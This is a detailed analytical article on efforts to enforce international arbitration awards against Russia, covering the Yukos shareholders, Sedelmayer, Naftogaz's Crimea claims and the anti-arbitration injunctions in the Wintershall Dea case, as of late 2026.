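After the Hague Court of Appeal restored the awards in February 2020, the shareholders tried to seize the rights to Stolichnaya, Moskovskaya and other vodka brands in the Benelux countries. A Russian state enterprise, Sojuzplodoimport, held the trademarks and had long fought a private vodka producer over them.

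Trademarks are attractive to creditors because they exist only to sell goods, so a state can hardly claim that it uses them to govern. It also cannot move a Benelux registration to Moscow. The obstacle was the rule that a state-owned company's property is not the state's. That rule applies less clearly to Sojuzplodoimport than to an ordinary company, because it is a "treasury enterprise", which under Russian law manages property that the state still owns. In June 2022, the Hague Court of Appeal allowed the shareholders to proceed against the trademarks. Even at a good price, though, the Benelux rights to some vodka brands could pay only a tiny part of the debt.

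### England: why Russia could not reargue immunity

In England, Russia first claimed immunity from jurisdiction, which again depended on whether it had agreed to arbitrate. A judge paused the case in June 2016, after a court in The Hague ruled for Russia on that question. Another judge partly lifted the pause in October 2022, after the Dutch Supreme Court ruled against Russia on the same question.

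The shareholders relied on issue estoppel, a rule that prevents a party from reopening a point it has already lost to the same opponent in a competent court, rather than asking the English court to interpret the treaty afresh. Mrs Justice Cockerill agreed on 1 November 2023. She held that the Dutch courts had made a final decision that Russia had agreed in writing to arbitrate, so Russia could not argue otherwise in England. The Court of Appeal upheld her decision on 12 February 2025.

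Russia then asked the UK Supreme Court to consider whether a foreign court's ruling can establish an exception to immunity in this way. The State Immunity Act gives Russia's position some support. It requires English judges to give effect to immunity even if the state does not appear to claim it, which suggests that they should satisfy themselves that an exception applies. But the justices refused permission to appeal on 27 June 2025 because, according to the UK Supreme Court's *The Russian Federation v Hulley Enterprises Limited and others*, the application raised no arguable point of law.

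The result also seems fair. Russia had asked the Dutch courts to decide whether it had agreed to arbitrate, and it benefited from a favourable answer for nearly four years. It would have been odd to reopen the question once the answer changed. The result makes a win at the seat much more valuable to an investor, because that win can also settle the hardest point in other countries. A final loss there could presumably do as much damage.

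### The High Court's ruling of 2 March 2026

Once the immunity question was settled, Russia argued that enforcement would violate English public policy because of the shareholders' conduct. It repeated the allegations of bribery and tax fraud it had made in the arbitration, and the accusations it had made in the Dutch courts about hidden documents and the payments to Illarionov.

A full trial of these allegations would have required an English judge to investigate Russian privatisation auctions of the 1990s. Instead, the court ordered a trial of preliminary issues, in which the judge mostly assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would make any difference. The hearing took six days in January 2026.

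Mr Justice Bright held in the High Court of Justice that nearly all of Russia's allegations would make no difference to enforcement. He wrote that the rules on enforcement "can be relied on by sinners, no less than by saints". Even if Russia could prove bribery and tax fraud at a trial, neither would be a defence to enforcement of the damages.

Illarionov's fee received the closest examination. Russia said that the payment was exorbitant and amounted to a bribe, that it had led him to give untrue evidence, and that the shareholders should have disclosed it under Article 21 of the Dutch code of civil procedure. The judge rejected each part of this:

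- Article 21 concerns the parties' duties to a court. The Dutch text uses the word *rechter*, which does not mean an arbitral tribunal, and the parties had agreed to follow a separate set of arbitration rules that left disclosure to the arbitrators.
- English law allows a party to pay a fee to an ordinary witness, so a similar payment in a foreign arbitration cannot be contrary to English public policy. Guidelines from the International Bar Association are stricter, but they deal with payments by lawyers, and Russia had accused the shareholders themselves.
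- The only statement by Illarionov that Russia had properly challenged in its written case was his job title. He had called himself Putin's chief economic adviser, and Russia said he was merely an economic adviser. This had no bearing on who won.

The judge was also surprised that Russia's lawyers had never asked about a fee. In the judge's view, Illarionov was about as likely as anyone to be paid, because he owed the shareholders no loyalty and is an outspoken believer in free markets.

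This last point is not entirely satisfying. Arbitrators would want to know that one side had paid a witness, and it seems better to require that side to disclose the payment than to leave the other side to guess. But the point matters little here, because most of what Illarionov said was undisputed.

Russia succeeded on one issue. The judge held that if the shareholders hid documents about who controlled them, enforcing the part of the awards that made Russia pay their costs could be against public policy. Presumably a tribunal that knew of the concealment might have awarded less in costs, even though it would have reached the same decision on the expropriation. English law lets a court enforce part of an award, so he separated the costs from the damages. In Hulley's case he allowed enforcement of $39.97 billion in damages but withheld it, for now, for $47.9 million in legal fees and €3.4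 million in arbitration costs. Those sums are just over 0.1% of the damages. The shareholders may still recover them if they disprove the concealment at a trial.

### The appeal and the £1 million

Russia has taken the ruling to the Court of Appeal. In October 2026 the court ordered it to put up nearly £1 million as security while the appeal continues, citing a "real risk" that Russia would refuse to pay if it lost, according to Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*. That is roughly what an appeal costs in legal fees, and about 0.002% of the debt.

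The order is still more useful than its size suggests. Forcing a state to pay a debt is difficult, but a court can attach conditions to something the state wants, such as the right to be heard. If an appellant does not provide the security, the court can ordinarily end its appeal, so Russia has a reason to pay this £1 million that it does not have for the other $66 billion.

If Russia loses the appeal, the shareholders will still have to find Russian property in England that is used for commercial purposes. They cannot seize any Bank of Russia reserves in London without the bank's written consent.

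### The United States: back to the first question

The American case has moved more slowly. In November 2023 the district court in Washington rejected Russia's claim to immunity, relying on the tribunal's conclusion that Russia had agreed to arbitrate. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for Washington, overturned that decision on 5 August 2025 and sent the case back.

The appeals court reasoned that if judges accepted the tribunal's finding that an arbitration agreement exists, arbitrators would in effect be deciding the jurisdiction of American courts. The district judge must therefore decide independently whether an agreement exists, a question the tribunal and three levels of Dutch court have already considered.

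The shareholders may have a shorter route. The English courts did not defer to the tribunal either, but they did defer to the Dutch judgments, and American courts can also treat a foreign judgment as settling a point between the same parties. If the district judge treats the Dutch judgments this way, the result in Washington could be close to the one in London. If not, the shareholders will have to argue the treaty and Russian law in full.

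Russia also petitioned the US Supreme Court, but this did not end the suit. In October 2026 the district court ordered the shareholders to explain why it should not pause their case, according to Law360's *Pause Mulled In $50B Yukos, Russia Award Case*. A parallel case raising the same underlying issue is before the D.C. Circuit, whose decision will bind the district court. Waiting would avoid duplicated work, but nearly twelve years after the shareholders filed their American claim, it would also leave that claim partly dependent on how well someone else argues the issue.

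### The reserves at Euroclear

The largest pool of Russian state money outside Russia is in Brussels. Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and central banks, has most of the Bank of Russia reserves the European Union froze in 2022. The Brussels Times' *Moscow court moves to recover €217 billion from Euroclear* puts the frozen Russian assets at Euroclear at around €180 billion, roughly three times the Yukos debt.

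On 13 February 2026 two of the three shareholders, Hulley and Veteran Petroleum, which together hold 96% of the damages, asked the French-speaking court of first instance in Brussels for permission to seize Russian assets at Euroclear that had a commercial purpose. They applied without notifying Russia. The court refused on 9 March, and they appealed to the Brussels Court of Appeal, where the case was still pending in the autumn. These details come from an order of the EU's General Court, quoted in ПРАЙМ's *Экс-акционеры ЮКОСа требуют российские активы в Euroclear* (2026), a report by a Russian state news agency.

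Belgian law makes such an application difficult. The 2015 law requires advance permission and proof of commercial use. Under a separate provision, a foreign central bank's assets in Belgium can be seized only by a creditor who can show that the bank uses them exclusively for commercial activity under private law. That is hard to prove for most of the money at Euroclear, because foreign reserves exist mainly to support a currency and pay for imports in a crisis.

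The shareholders looked for help in another case, the Bank of Russia's challenge to an EU regulation. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) prohibits any direct or indirect transfer of the bank's assets in the EU and cites a treaty article on economic emergencies as its legal basis. The EU's member governments adopted it under that article by majority vote in December 2025. On 27 February 2026 the bank asked the General Court to annul the regulation, arguing, among other things, that it violated the bank's immunity and right to property and that the governments had needed a unanimous vote.

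Hulley and Veteran applied to join that case on the EU's side. They said the regulation helped them argue in Belgium that the funds were open to seizure, even though a ban on transfers seems to obstruct anyone who wants to be paid from the assets. Presumably they meant that reserves the bank cannot move no longer serve any central banking function.

The General Court turned them down on 29 September 2026. It held that they had not shown a "direct and existing" interest in the outcome, and that the regulation does not deal with private creditors' attempts to collect through national courts. It did admit twelve member states, the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief despite the Bank of Russia's objections, according to РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026).

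The refusal may do the shareholders little harm. They had only an indirect interest in the case, because upholding or annulling the regulation would not decide whether Belgian law protects the money from them. They can also use part of the court's reasoning. If the regulation does not govern seizures by private creditors, the Brussels judges can decide the matter under Belgian law. It is less clear that Euroclear could hand over the money while the ban on transfers remains in force. Until the EU lifts the ban, a seizure order might give the shareholders only a place in the queue of creditors.

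The former owners of Yukos would not be the only ones seeking Russia's frozen reserves. European governments have debated for years how to use them for Ukraine, and the Bank of Russia wants them back. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay the bank 18.2 trillion roubles, about €217 billion, over the freeze. If Euroclear paid part of the reserves to the former owners of Yukos, Russian courts would be unlikely to reduce that sum to account for the payment.

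### How fast the debt grows, and what the search has cost

The damages came to $50.02 billion. By March 2026 they had grown to over $66 billion with interest, according to the shareholders' barristers in 4 Stone Buildings' *Yukos arbitration award against Russia* (2026). Interest started on 15 January 2015 and compounds annually, so the implied average rate over those 11.1 years is:

(66 ÷ 50.02)^(1 ÷ 11.1) − 1 ≈ 2.5% a year

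The interest rate resets every January to the yield on ten-year US Treasury bonds. That yield was below 2% in January 2015 and above 4% ten years later, so the debt now grows faster than it would at the average rate. At 4%, it increases by about $2.6 billion a year.

The end of the High Court's judgment gives a different starting date for interest, 18 July 2014. This is probably a slip, because the award quoted a few paragraphs earlier has the January date, but six months of interest comes to around half a billion dollars. The shareholders have also asked for interest at the English rate for court judgments from the day judgment is entered. The standard rate is 8%, which would add more than $5 billion a year to this debt, though the court can choose another rate for a judgment in dollars.

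The shareholders do not appear to have collected anything. The full damages with interest come to about $66 billion, with no deduction for payments, and the High Court gave judgment for the full damages. Russia has made no known voluntary payment, and the Belgian and French freezes ended without any known recovery.

Only part of the cost is public. The tribunal awarded the shareholders $60 million towards their legal fees, only a portion of what they had spent on the arbitration. They have since litigated for twelve years in several countries. Mr Justice Bright remarked that both sides had brought extremely large teams to his court.

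The expense is still small compared with the claim. If the whole campaign had cost $200 million, the shareholders would need to collect only 0.3% of the debt to cover it, so one large seizure could justify years of failed attempts. Interest gives Russia little reason to settle early, because another $2 billion a year makes no practical difference to a state that does not intend to pay.

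## Smaller claims against Russia: buildings in Europe and a ship in Svalbard

Several creditors with smaller claims than the Yukos shareholders' have had Russian property auctioned or frozen. Franz Sedelmayer, a German businessman, forced auctions of Russian buildings in Germany and Sweden to collect an award of $2.35 million. Naftogaz, Ukraine's state energy company, holds an award of about $4.2 billion for assets it lost in Crimea. Since 2024 it has frozen Russian buildings in Finland, Austria and Norway, and a ship in Svalbard, but it is not known to have sold any of them.

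### Sedelmayer in the German courts

In the early 1990s Sedelmayer ran a security firm from a mansion in St Petersburg. From December 1994 the Russian authorities took the firm's assets without compensation. He sued under a 1989 treaty between Germany and the Soviet Union, and in July 1998 a tribunal in Stockholm awarded him $2,350,000 plus interest (CIS Arbitration Forum, *Chasing the Russian Federation*), which Russia refused to pay.

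A Berlin court declared the award enforceable in 2001, and Sedelmayer first went after money that others in Germany owed to Russia. European Court of Human Rights' *Sedelmayer v. Germany* (2009), which misprints the award as $235 million, describes two attempts:

- Germany owed the Russian embassy refunds of value-added tax on its purchases. Russia declared that it used the refunds only to run its diplomatic missions, and the German courts held them immune.
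- Lufthansa owed Russia fees for permission to fly over and land in the country. The courts held that these fees paid for air traffic administration, a government function, and that the debt arose in Russia, beyond the reach of a German court.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice confirmed both results in October 2005. On the tax refunds, it accepted Russia's assurance about the money as sufficient and said that asking for details would interfere in a foreign state's affairs. Under that approach, a state can protect some of its property simply by describing it in the right way.

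Sedelmayer complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany was in effect giving Russia absolute immunity. The court disagreed, partly because German courts had already let him pursue a Russian property in Cologne, a former Soviet trade office. A German court ordered its sale in 2006. A Russian state enterprise, which by then owned the land, claimed immunity, but the Frankfurt appeal court found that the land served no sovereign purpose.

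A Kremlin-controlled firm won the 2008 auction and avoided paying anything, according to The Moscow Times (2010).

### Forty-eight flats in Lidingö

Sedelmayer's Swedish case began with a much smaller debt. Russia had asked the Swedish courts to declare the award void, and when it lost in 2002, the Stockholm District Court ordered it to pay his legal costs of 1,641,692 kronor and $138,898, a little over $300,000 in total. Wrange (2012) points out in *Sedelmayer v. Russian Federation* that the Swedish seizure enforced this costs order, not the award.

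Sedelmayer asked the Swedish Enforcement Authority to seize a block of flats in Lidingö, next to Stockholm, along with its rents. The registered owner was Russia's trade delegation, which had announced in 1976 that it was moving its offices to another building. The authority refused in 2005 and a district court upheld the refusal, but an appeal court reversed it in 2009.

Russia appealed to Sweden's Supreme Court and said that it used the building only for official purposes. Its own account of the 48 flats, which Högsta domstolen's *Beschluss des Obersten Gerichts Schwedens* (2011) records, did not help:

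- 4 housed diplomats, and 11 housed other staff of the embassy or trade delegation;
- 13 housed students and researchers visiting under an agreement between Russia and Sweden on farming and food;
- 14 served as temporary lodgings and offices for people on official business;
- 6 housed people with special needs and the daughter of a former diplomat.

There was also an archive and a garage for diplomatic cars. Sedelmayer presented evidence that about sixty people had registered the building as their home. None of them was on the Foreign Ministry's list of diplomats, and ten were Swedish citizens. Two companies, one of them an estate agent, also gave it as their address.

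The Supreme Court ruled for Sedelmayer on 1 July 2011. It held that a state's building is immune only if the state uses it for official functions or something close to them, and that owning it without making a profit is not enough. A building is immune if a considerable part of it, even less than half, serves as embassy offices. In Lidingö only 15 flats, the archive and the garage had a close connection with diplomacy. Housing the researchers did not count as an official use because they had made private arrangements with Russia.

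Russia also said that from July 2010 everyone living there would have diplomatic immunity. The court ignored this because it looked at how the building was used when the case reached the Enforcement Authority. The date matters because if courts looked at current use, a state could defeat a seizure by moving diplomats in.

This test is better for creditors than the British one. The Swedish court described most of the building's use as private and non-commercial, which was enough to allow seizure, whereas a creditor in London has to show a commercial purpose. The Swedish judges also held that rent is typically commercial property because it comes from a private transaction, even if the state spends it on upkeep. The UK Supreme Court took the opposite view on rent a year later in *SerVaas*.

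### What Sedelmayer recovered

*German Foreign Investor Strikes Blow against Russia* (Kimer, 2014) reports that auctions of Russian property in Sweden raised €8 million in five months. In the last auction, on 18 February 2014, a complex that had housed the trade mission sold for €2.3 million. Kimer is a public relations consultant whose account favours Sedelmayer. The €8 million is more than three times the award before interest, so it may be the total that buyers paid, only part of which went to Sedelmayer.

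It is also unclear whether the February sale was completed. In September 2014 the Enforcement Authority was putting the trade mission building up for auction (*Moscow Slams Sweden's Move to Sell Russian Trade Building*, The Moscow Times, 2014), and Russia said it would not recognise the sale. Still, Sedelmayer seems to have recovered a large part of his award, perhaps all of it, some sixteen years after he won.

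Both governments made this harder. Kimer reports that Sweden's foreign minister, Carl Bildt, tried to get the authorities to drop the case, and a parliamentary committee reprimanded him for it. Russia threatened a "symmetrical" response against Swedish diplomatic property.

A St Petersburg court had found that Sedelmayer owed Russia $65.6 million in connection with unpaid taxes. Russia also asked the German courts to set this off against what it owed him under the Swedish costs orders, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused. According to Dispute Resolution Germany, the court regarded the claim as a tax demand, which a foreign state cannot enforce in Germany by presenting it as an ordinary civil debt.

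The Swedish ruling protects any building with a considerable amount of embassy office space, whatever else the building is used for. Sedelmayer therefore overstated the precedent when he thought it would let other investors seize any "mixed use" building. But creditors can still learn from the ruling to look for houses and flats that a state owns abroad and no longer needs for diplomacy. Russia inherited many of these from the Soviet Union.

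### Why a treaty with Russia covered Crimea

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014, and Ukrainian companies lost their property there. Several sued under a 1998 investment treaty between the two countries, which protects Ukrainian investments in the territory of Russia.

Russia argued that the treaty could not apply. It said that the companies had invested in their own country, because Crimea was Ukrainian when the two countries made the treaty, and that Russia's later actions could not turn those investments into foreign ones.

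The arbitrators avoided deciding who owned Crimea. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Enforcement of Arbitral Awards against Russia for Expropriation of Property in Crimea*, they asked only whether Russia controlled the peninsula when it took the property. Nobody disputed that it did, and the arbitrators held that this control made Crimea Russian "territory" under the treaty. The Ukrainian companies could therefore win without conceding that Crimea belonged to Russia.

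The arbitrators' reading of the treaty seems better than Russia's. Russia treats Crimea as its own territory for every other purpose, and on its reading a state that takes a neighbour's land along with the factories on it would owe the owners less than a state that takes only the factories. Russia's objection still has some force, since countries sign investment treaties to attract money from abroad and none of these companies had sent money abroad.

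Naftogaz has the largest of these awards. S&P Global (2024) lists the company's losses as a gas producer, underground storage, pipelines, two drilling rigs worth $400 million each and, according to Ukrainian officials, more than 2 billion cubic metres of stored gas. Naftogaz began arbitration in 2016. The tribunal found Russia liable in February 2019 and in April 2023 ordered it to pay about $4.2 billion, or more than $5 billion with interest.

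Tribunals are still issuing awards against Russia, and each new award adds a creditor looking for the same kinds of Russian property. In October 2026 tribunals in The Hague ordered Russia to pay more than $327 million to PrivatBank, a Ukrainian bank, according to РБК-Україна's *Перемога після 11 років суду* (2026). They also ordered it to pay $11.5 million to the operator of Belbek airport and the businessman Ihor Kolomoisky, according to Укрінформ's *Арбітраж у Гаазі зобов’язав Росію виплатити Коломойському та «Аеропорту Бельбек» $11,5 мільйона*.

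### Finland and Austria

In October 2024 the Helsinki District Court froze Russian property at Naftogaz's request. Naftogaz called this the first publicly known seizure outside Ukraine to enforce a Crimea award. The freeze now covers more than 40 properties worth over €40 million, according to The Moscow Times' *Финляндия и Австрия арестовали российскую недвижимость на $500 млн по иску «Нафтогаза»* (2026). The properties include flats and the Russian Centre of Science and Culture in Helsinki.

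In July 2025, a Vienna district court declared the award enforceable in Austria and allowed execution against Russian property. Naftogaz has targeted 23 properties there worth more than €120 million, including blocks of flats in Vienna, a villa in Salzburg and a former residence of the Soviet ambassador in Purkersdorf. The court also gave Naftogaz access to Russian bank deposits and movable property. Vindobona's *Explosive Legal Dispute in Vienna* (2025) reports that auction proceedings had begun for two of the Vienna properties, including the former office of the news agency TASS.

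Russia appealed, and in March 2026 a higher court in Vienna upheld the order. But the courts have not yet decided whether the buildings are immune, and until they do, Naftogaz cannot put them up for sale. Russia says it uses the buildings for state purposes, and the Austrian Foreign Ministry has been advising on the question. Much will depend on who was living in the buildings and when, as it did in Lidingö.

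### The *Professor Molchanov*

Russia runs a coal-mining settlement, Barentsburg, on the Norwegian Arctic archipelago of Svalbard through the state-owned company Arktikugol. In the summer of 2026 the *Professor Molchanov*, a Russian state-owned research vessel, was sailing between Barentsburg and Murmansk. Naftogaz's Norwegian lawyers concluded that the ship had no immunity and prepared their application before it arrived, according to 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian broadcaster summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report. A district court in northern Norway granted the application on 31 August, and the authorities arrested the ship in Barentsburg on 2 September.

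Arktikugol, which had chartered the ship, asked the court to release it, arguing that it was vital for supplying the Russian settlements. Nilsen (2026), in *Naftogaz targets Russian properties in Oslo after Svalbard move*, disputes this. The ship had carried tourists, journalists, priests and workers, while cargo vessels brought the food, fuel and machinery. The ship's use matters because carrying paying visitors looks more commercial and less like a public service than supplying a remote settlement does.

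The court did not need to resolve this, because it ruled on 28 October that Arktikugol could not challenge the arrest. The company did not own the ship, and its charter had expired on 15 October. The court ordered it to pay 2,882,000 kroner (roughly $300,000) towards the Ukrainian side's legal costs (Zagore, 2026, *Professor Molchanov to remain under arrest*). Arktikugol can appeal, and the court added that Russia, as the actual defendant, is free to contest the arrest.

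Besides the ship, Naftogaz has seized Russki Dom, a travel centre in the Svalbard town of Longyearbyen, along with 62 snowmobiles, 15 cars and four bank accounts. On 22 September the Oslo District Court froze five Russian properties in the capital, including a block of flats, without first hearing Russia. It refused to freeze a sixth because Russia used it for diplomacy. *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, the Russian government's newspaper, reports that the court will lift the freeze if Russia provides a guarantee of 40 billion kroner. That is about the size of the original award, so Russia is unlikely to provide it to free five properties.

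In mid-September, after protests from Moscow, the Norwegian government rushed through a regulation to protect supply lines to the Russian settlements on Svalbard. Its response was similar to those of Belgium and France after the Yukos seizures, but narrower. Although Norway firmly supports Ukraine, it too had reasons to limit what a creditor of Russia could do on its territory.

### The value of what Naftogaz has seized

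| Place | Property | Reported value | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | More than 40 properties | Over €40 million | Frozen |
| Austria | 23 properties | Over €120 million | Execution granted, immunity undecided, no sale allowed yet |
| Oslo | Five properties | Not published | Frozen; Russia may contest |
| Svalbard | The *Professor Molchanov* | Not published | Under arrest; Arktikugol may appeal |
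| Svalbard | Russki Dom | Not published | Seized |

Press reports value the Finnish and Austrian seizures at about $500 million, a figure from Covington & Burling, the American law firm that represents Naftogaz. The itemised values add up to only about €160 million, or around $180 million. The firm's figure may include bank deposits and other property missing from the published lists, or use higher valuations, but its breakdown is not public. The lower figure is safer because it refers to identifiable buildings.

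If Naftogaz sold everything it has seized in Finland and Austria at full value, it would recover less than 4% of the $5 billion it is owed if the property is worth $180 million, or 10% if it is worth $500 million. Sedelmayer needed only a few buildings to cover his award, while Naftogaz would need about 1,700 more properties at the average value of those in Finland and Austria.

### The American rulings of 2026

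The United States has become more promising for the Crimea creditors than for the Yukos shareholders. In *Stabil v. Russian Federation*, the D.C. Circuit let DTEK Krymenergo, an electricity distributor, and the former owners of 31 petrol stations in Crimea proceed against Russia.

A creditor relying on the arbitration exception to immunity has to show that an arbitration agreement exists, that there is an award, and that a treaty may govern its enforcement. Russia denied the first and third points. It said there was no agreement because the 1998 investment treaty did not cover Crimea. The court replied that this argument concerned the agreement's scope, which the arbitrators decide. An American judge decides only whether an agreement exists, and the investment treaty plainly contains one.

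The same distinction helped Russia in the Yukos case, because Russia could deny that it had ever agreed to arbitrate. It cannot deny that it agreed to arbitrate in its treaty with Ukraine.

On the third requirement, Russia argued that the United States applies the New York Convention only to commercial disputes, and that this one was geopolitical because it was really about sovereignty over Crimea. The court held that taking over petrol stations and a power company was commercial enough. It also rejected a constitutional objection that the case had too little connection with the United States, holding that foreign states have no right to due process.

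Transnational Litigation Blog criticises parts of this reasoning because an agreement's existence can be hard to separate from its scope. An agreement between Russia and Ukraine to arbitrate some unrelated subject in another region would presumably not be enough, but a judge would have to look at its scope to explain why. The criticism is fair, but it hardly affects this case because the companies relied on a treaty about the expropriation of investments.

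Naftogaz filed its own suit in Washington in June 2023. In late October 2026 a federal judge allowed it to proceed and rejected Russia's argument that there was no arbitration agreement, according to Law360's *Russia Can't Duck $5B Ukraine Energy Co. Award Suit*. Naftogaz had already obtained recognition of the award in England in December 2023. In both countries it still has to find commercial property that belongs to the Russian state.

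### A reversal in Kazakhstan

Naftogaz also has a $1.4 billion commercial award against Gazprom, the Russian state gas company. The award arose from a 2019 contract for carrying Russian gas across Ukraine rather than from the investment treaty. Because Gazprom is the debtor, Naftogaz can pursue the company's property without proving that Gazprom is the Russian state's alter ego.

In May 2026 the court of the Astana International Financial Centre, a special commercial zone in Kazakhstan, recognised the award. Kazakhstan's justice ministry soon announced that it would not enforce the decision because the dispute had no legal connection with the country. The Moscow Times' *Kazakhstan Court Overturns $1.4Bln Naftogaz Arbitration Award Against Gazprom* (2026) reports that on 7 July a judge of the same court withdrew the order and held that the court had no jurisdiction to make it. The award itself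 still stands, despite the article's headline, because a court in Kazakhstan cannot annul an award made in Switzerland. Naftogaz can try to enforce it elsewhere, but it has lost access to Gazprom's property in Kazakhstan, where the company does substantial business.

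## Wintershall Dea: how Russia penalises those who arbitrate against it

In the Yukos and Crimea cases, Russia mostly fought awards after tribunals had made them. With Wintershall Dea, a German energy company, it has used its own courts to try to stop the arbitration before there is an award. A Moscow court issued an anti-arbitration injunction (an order not to start or continue an arbitration) against Wintershall, its lawyers and the arbitrators, and then ordered them to pay Russia €7.5 billion for continuing. Russia is not known to have collected any of this, but two of the three original arbitrators have withdrawn.

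### What Wintershall lost

Wintershall produced gas in Siberia through joint ventures with Gazprom. It owned 50% of Achimgaz, 25% of Achim Development, 25% of Severneftegazprom and stakes in two companies that traded the gas. LawChakra's *Former CJI DY Chandrachud Appointed as Appointing Authority in Wintershall vs Russia* reports that the ventures produced the equivalent of 276,000 barrels of oil a day in 2022.

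On 19 December 2023 President Putin signed two decrees that moved these interests to newly created Russian companies. The decrees provided for Wintershall to be paid for the stakes, but the company thought both the price and its chances of getting the money out of Russia were highly uncertain. It also lost access to more than €2 billion in cash that it had expected from the ventures.

Wintershall confirmed in a statement carried by the Russian state agency TASS that it had begun two arbitrations. The first relies on the 1989 treaty between Germany and the Soviet Union that Sedelmayer used. The second, for at least €7.5 billion, relies on the Energy Charter Treaty. Russia has tried to stop the second.

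Because Russia stopped applying the Energy Charter Treaty in October 2009, Wintershall presumably relies on the clause that protects earlier investments until October 2029. That period covers the 2023 decrees, but Wintershall would have to show that it made each investment before the 2009 cut-off.

The Prosecutor General's Office, which represents Russia in the Moscow case, also argues on the merits that Wintershall endangered the gas fields by complying with sanctions and that the decrees kept the fields running safely, according to Интерфакс's *Иск Генпрокуратуры о лишении статуса арбитра по делу с Wintershall отложен* (2026). Russia could have put this defence to the arbitrators.

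### Article 248

Russia's commercial courts are called arbitrazh courts, but they are state courts and do not conduct arbitration. In 2020 the Lugovoy Law added two articles to their procedural code. Article 248.1 gives them exclusive jurisdiction over disputes that involve Russian parties under foreign sanctions or that arise from sanctions, on the theory that such parties cannot get a fair hearing abroad. Article 248.2 lets them prohibit the other side from continuing a case abroad and set a penalty if it disobeys.

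Russian companies have used these articles against foreign business partners. In March 2024 a St Petersburg court ordered the German energy company Uniper and a fellow claimant to drop their arbitration against Gazprom Export or pay €14.3 billion, the amount they were claiming (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, *Search for Justice in an Imperfect World*, 2024). The tribunal apparently ignored the order and awarded €13 billion (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, *Dealing with Anti-Arbitration Injunctions in International Commercial Arbitration*, 2025).

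The bank UniCredit gave in to a much smaller threat. A Russian company, RusChemAlliance, had sued it in St Petersburg for about €444 million under bonds that the bank said it could not pay because of sanctions. Debevoise's *England and Wales Court of Appeal Addresses Russia* (2025) explains that the English courts ordered RusChemAlliance to stop because the parties had agreed to arbitrate in Paris. In December 2024 the St Petersburg court told UniCredit to do everything it could to cancel the effect of the English order, or pay €250 million. UniCredit complied, which NYU Law's *Stress-Testing Arbitration* attributes to the bank having significant assets in Russia, while RusChemAlliance had none abroad that the English courts could threaten.

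These orders are still common. In June 2026 the pipeline company NET4GAS reported such a ban, with a penalty equal to the principal of its claim against Gazprom Export, according to Transnational Dispute Management's *NET4GAS v Gazprom Export* (2026). ПРАЙМ's *"Дочка" SEFE заплатит "Газпром экспорту" при нарушении антиискового запрета* (2026) reports that the same month, the St Petersburg court set a penalty of more than €601 million for a subsidiary of the German gas company SEFE if it violates such a ban.

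### The Moscow injunctions and the grounds for them

The Wintershall case extended this method to a treaty claim against the state itself. On 29 April 2025 the Moscow court ordered the arbitration suspended while it considered the Prosecutor General's request for a permanent ban. The order covered Wintershall, its Frankfurt law firm Aurelius Cotta, the three arbitrators and the Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA), which administers the case. It was the first time a Russian court had restrained a party's lawyers, foreign arbitrators or an arbitral institution, according to Kulkov and Khalyavina in *Commercial Court of Moscow grants interim anti-arbitration injunctions against German investor*.

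The Arbitrazh Court of the City of Moscow's *Order for interim measures* (2025) rests mainly on alleged bias and undisclosed conflicts of interest:

- Charles Poncet, from Switzerland, had not disclosed his removal in 2023 from an arbitration between Crescent Petroleum and Iran's national oil company. The Prosecutor General said that the reason had been intolerance towards Muslims, who are Russia's second-largest religious group.
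- Olufunke Adekoya, the presiding arbitrator, had allegedly concealed that a British scheme for registering foreign influence obliged her to report all her contacts with Russia. The order treats her as British but gives her address as Lagos, Nigeria.
- The order contains no specific allegation against Hamid Gharavi, from France. The Prosecutor General said that all three arbitrators lived in "unfriendly" states, Russia's term for countries that have taken measures against it, and were susceptible to anti-Russian propaganda.

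The court cited a 2024 Russian Supreme Court ruling that judges should presume arbitrators from unfriendly countries to be biased against Russia. The court also refused to apply the immunity in the arbitrators' terms of appointment because, it said, they had concealed important information.

The PCA's location also counted against it, because the Netherlands is on Russia's list of unfriendly states. But the tribunal had chosen the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) as the seat, a business district with its own common-law courts in a country not on that list.

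The complaint about Poncet has some merit. The International Bar Association's guidelines tell arbitrators to disclose when in doubt, and most parties would want to know that another tribunal had removed an arbitrator for prejudice. But the usual remedy is to challenge the arbitrator under the arbitration rules. The Moscow order itself cites a case between Ukraine and Russia in which two arbitrators were removed for signing a declaration that condemned Russia's aggression.

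The Prosecutor General argued that Russia could not use this remedy because the PCA's secretary-general was hostile to Russia. Yet Russia soon challenged two of the arbitrators, and DY Chandrachud, a former chief justice of India, was given the task of deciding the challenges. This makes it hard to accept that only a Moscow court could fairly hear Russia's complaints of bias.

In September 2025 the court made the ban permanent, except for the PCA, which the Prosecutor General had left out of the final request. It prohibited Poncet and Adekoya from requesting evidence, holding hearings or issuing an award, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). It set the penalty for disobedience at €7.5 billion, the amount of Wintershall's claim. None of the defendants took part. The only reported appeal was by Russia's own energy ministry, which supported the ban but wanted the judgment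 to cover bias in more detail, according to rusbankrot.ru's *The court has awarded €7.5 billion in damages to Wintershall*. The appeal court upheld the decision.

### The tribunal's counter-order and the Dubai court

One of the three arbitrators had resigned in the spring of 2025 because Russia had not acted on his request to end the injunctions and protect the tribunal and the lawyers from prosecution. LawChakra does not name him, but it was almost certainly Gharavi, since the September ban covered only the other two.

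In May the two remaining arbitrators paused the case on condition that Russia end its court proceedings. On 24 May they resumed it and ordered Russia to terminate the injunctions and start no new legal action that could harm the arbitration. Lawyers call such an order an anti-anti-suit injunction. A tribunal cannot enforce one itself, so Wintershall took it to the courts of the seat.

On 19 November 2025 Sir Jeremy Cooke, a judge of the DIFC Courts, recognised the tribunal's order. He forbade Russia to proceed with a Moscow hearing on the penalty or to enforce the ban. He also attached a penal notice, a formal warning that Russia could be in contempt of court if it disobeyed and that anyone who helped it do so could face prison, fines or the loss of assets. Gareev (2026), in *Wintershall Dea (II)*, describes this as the first such notice against a state.

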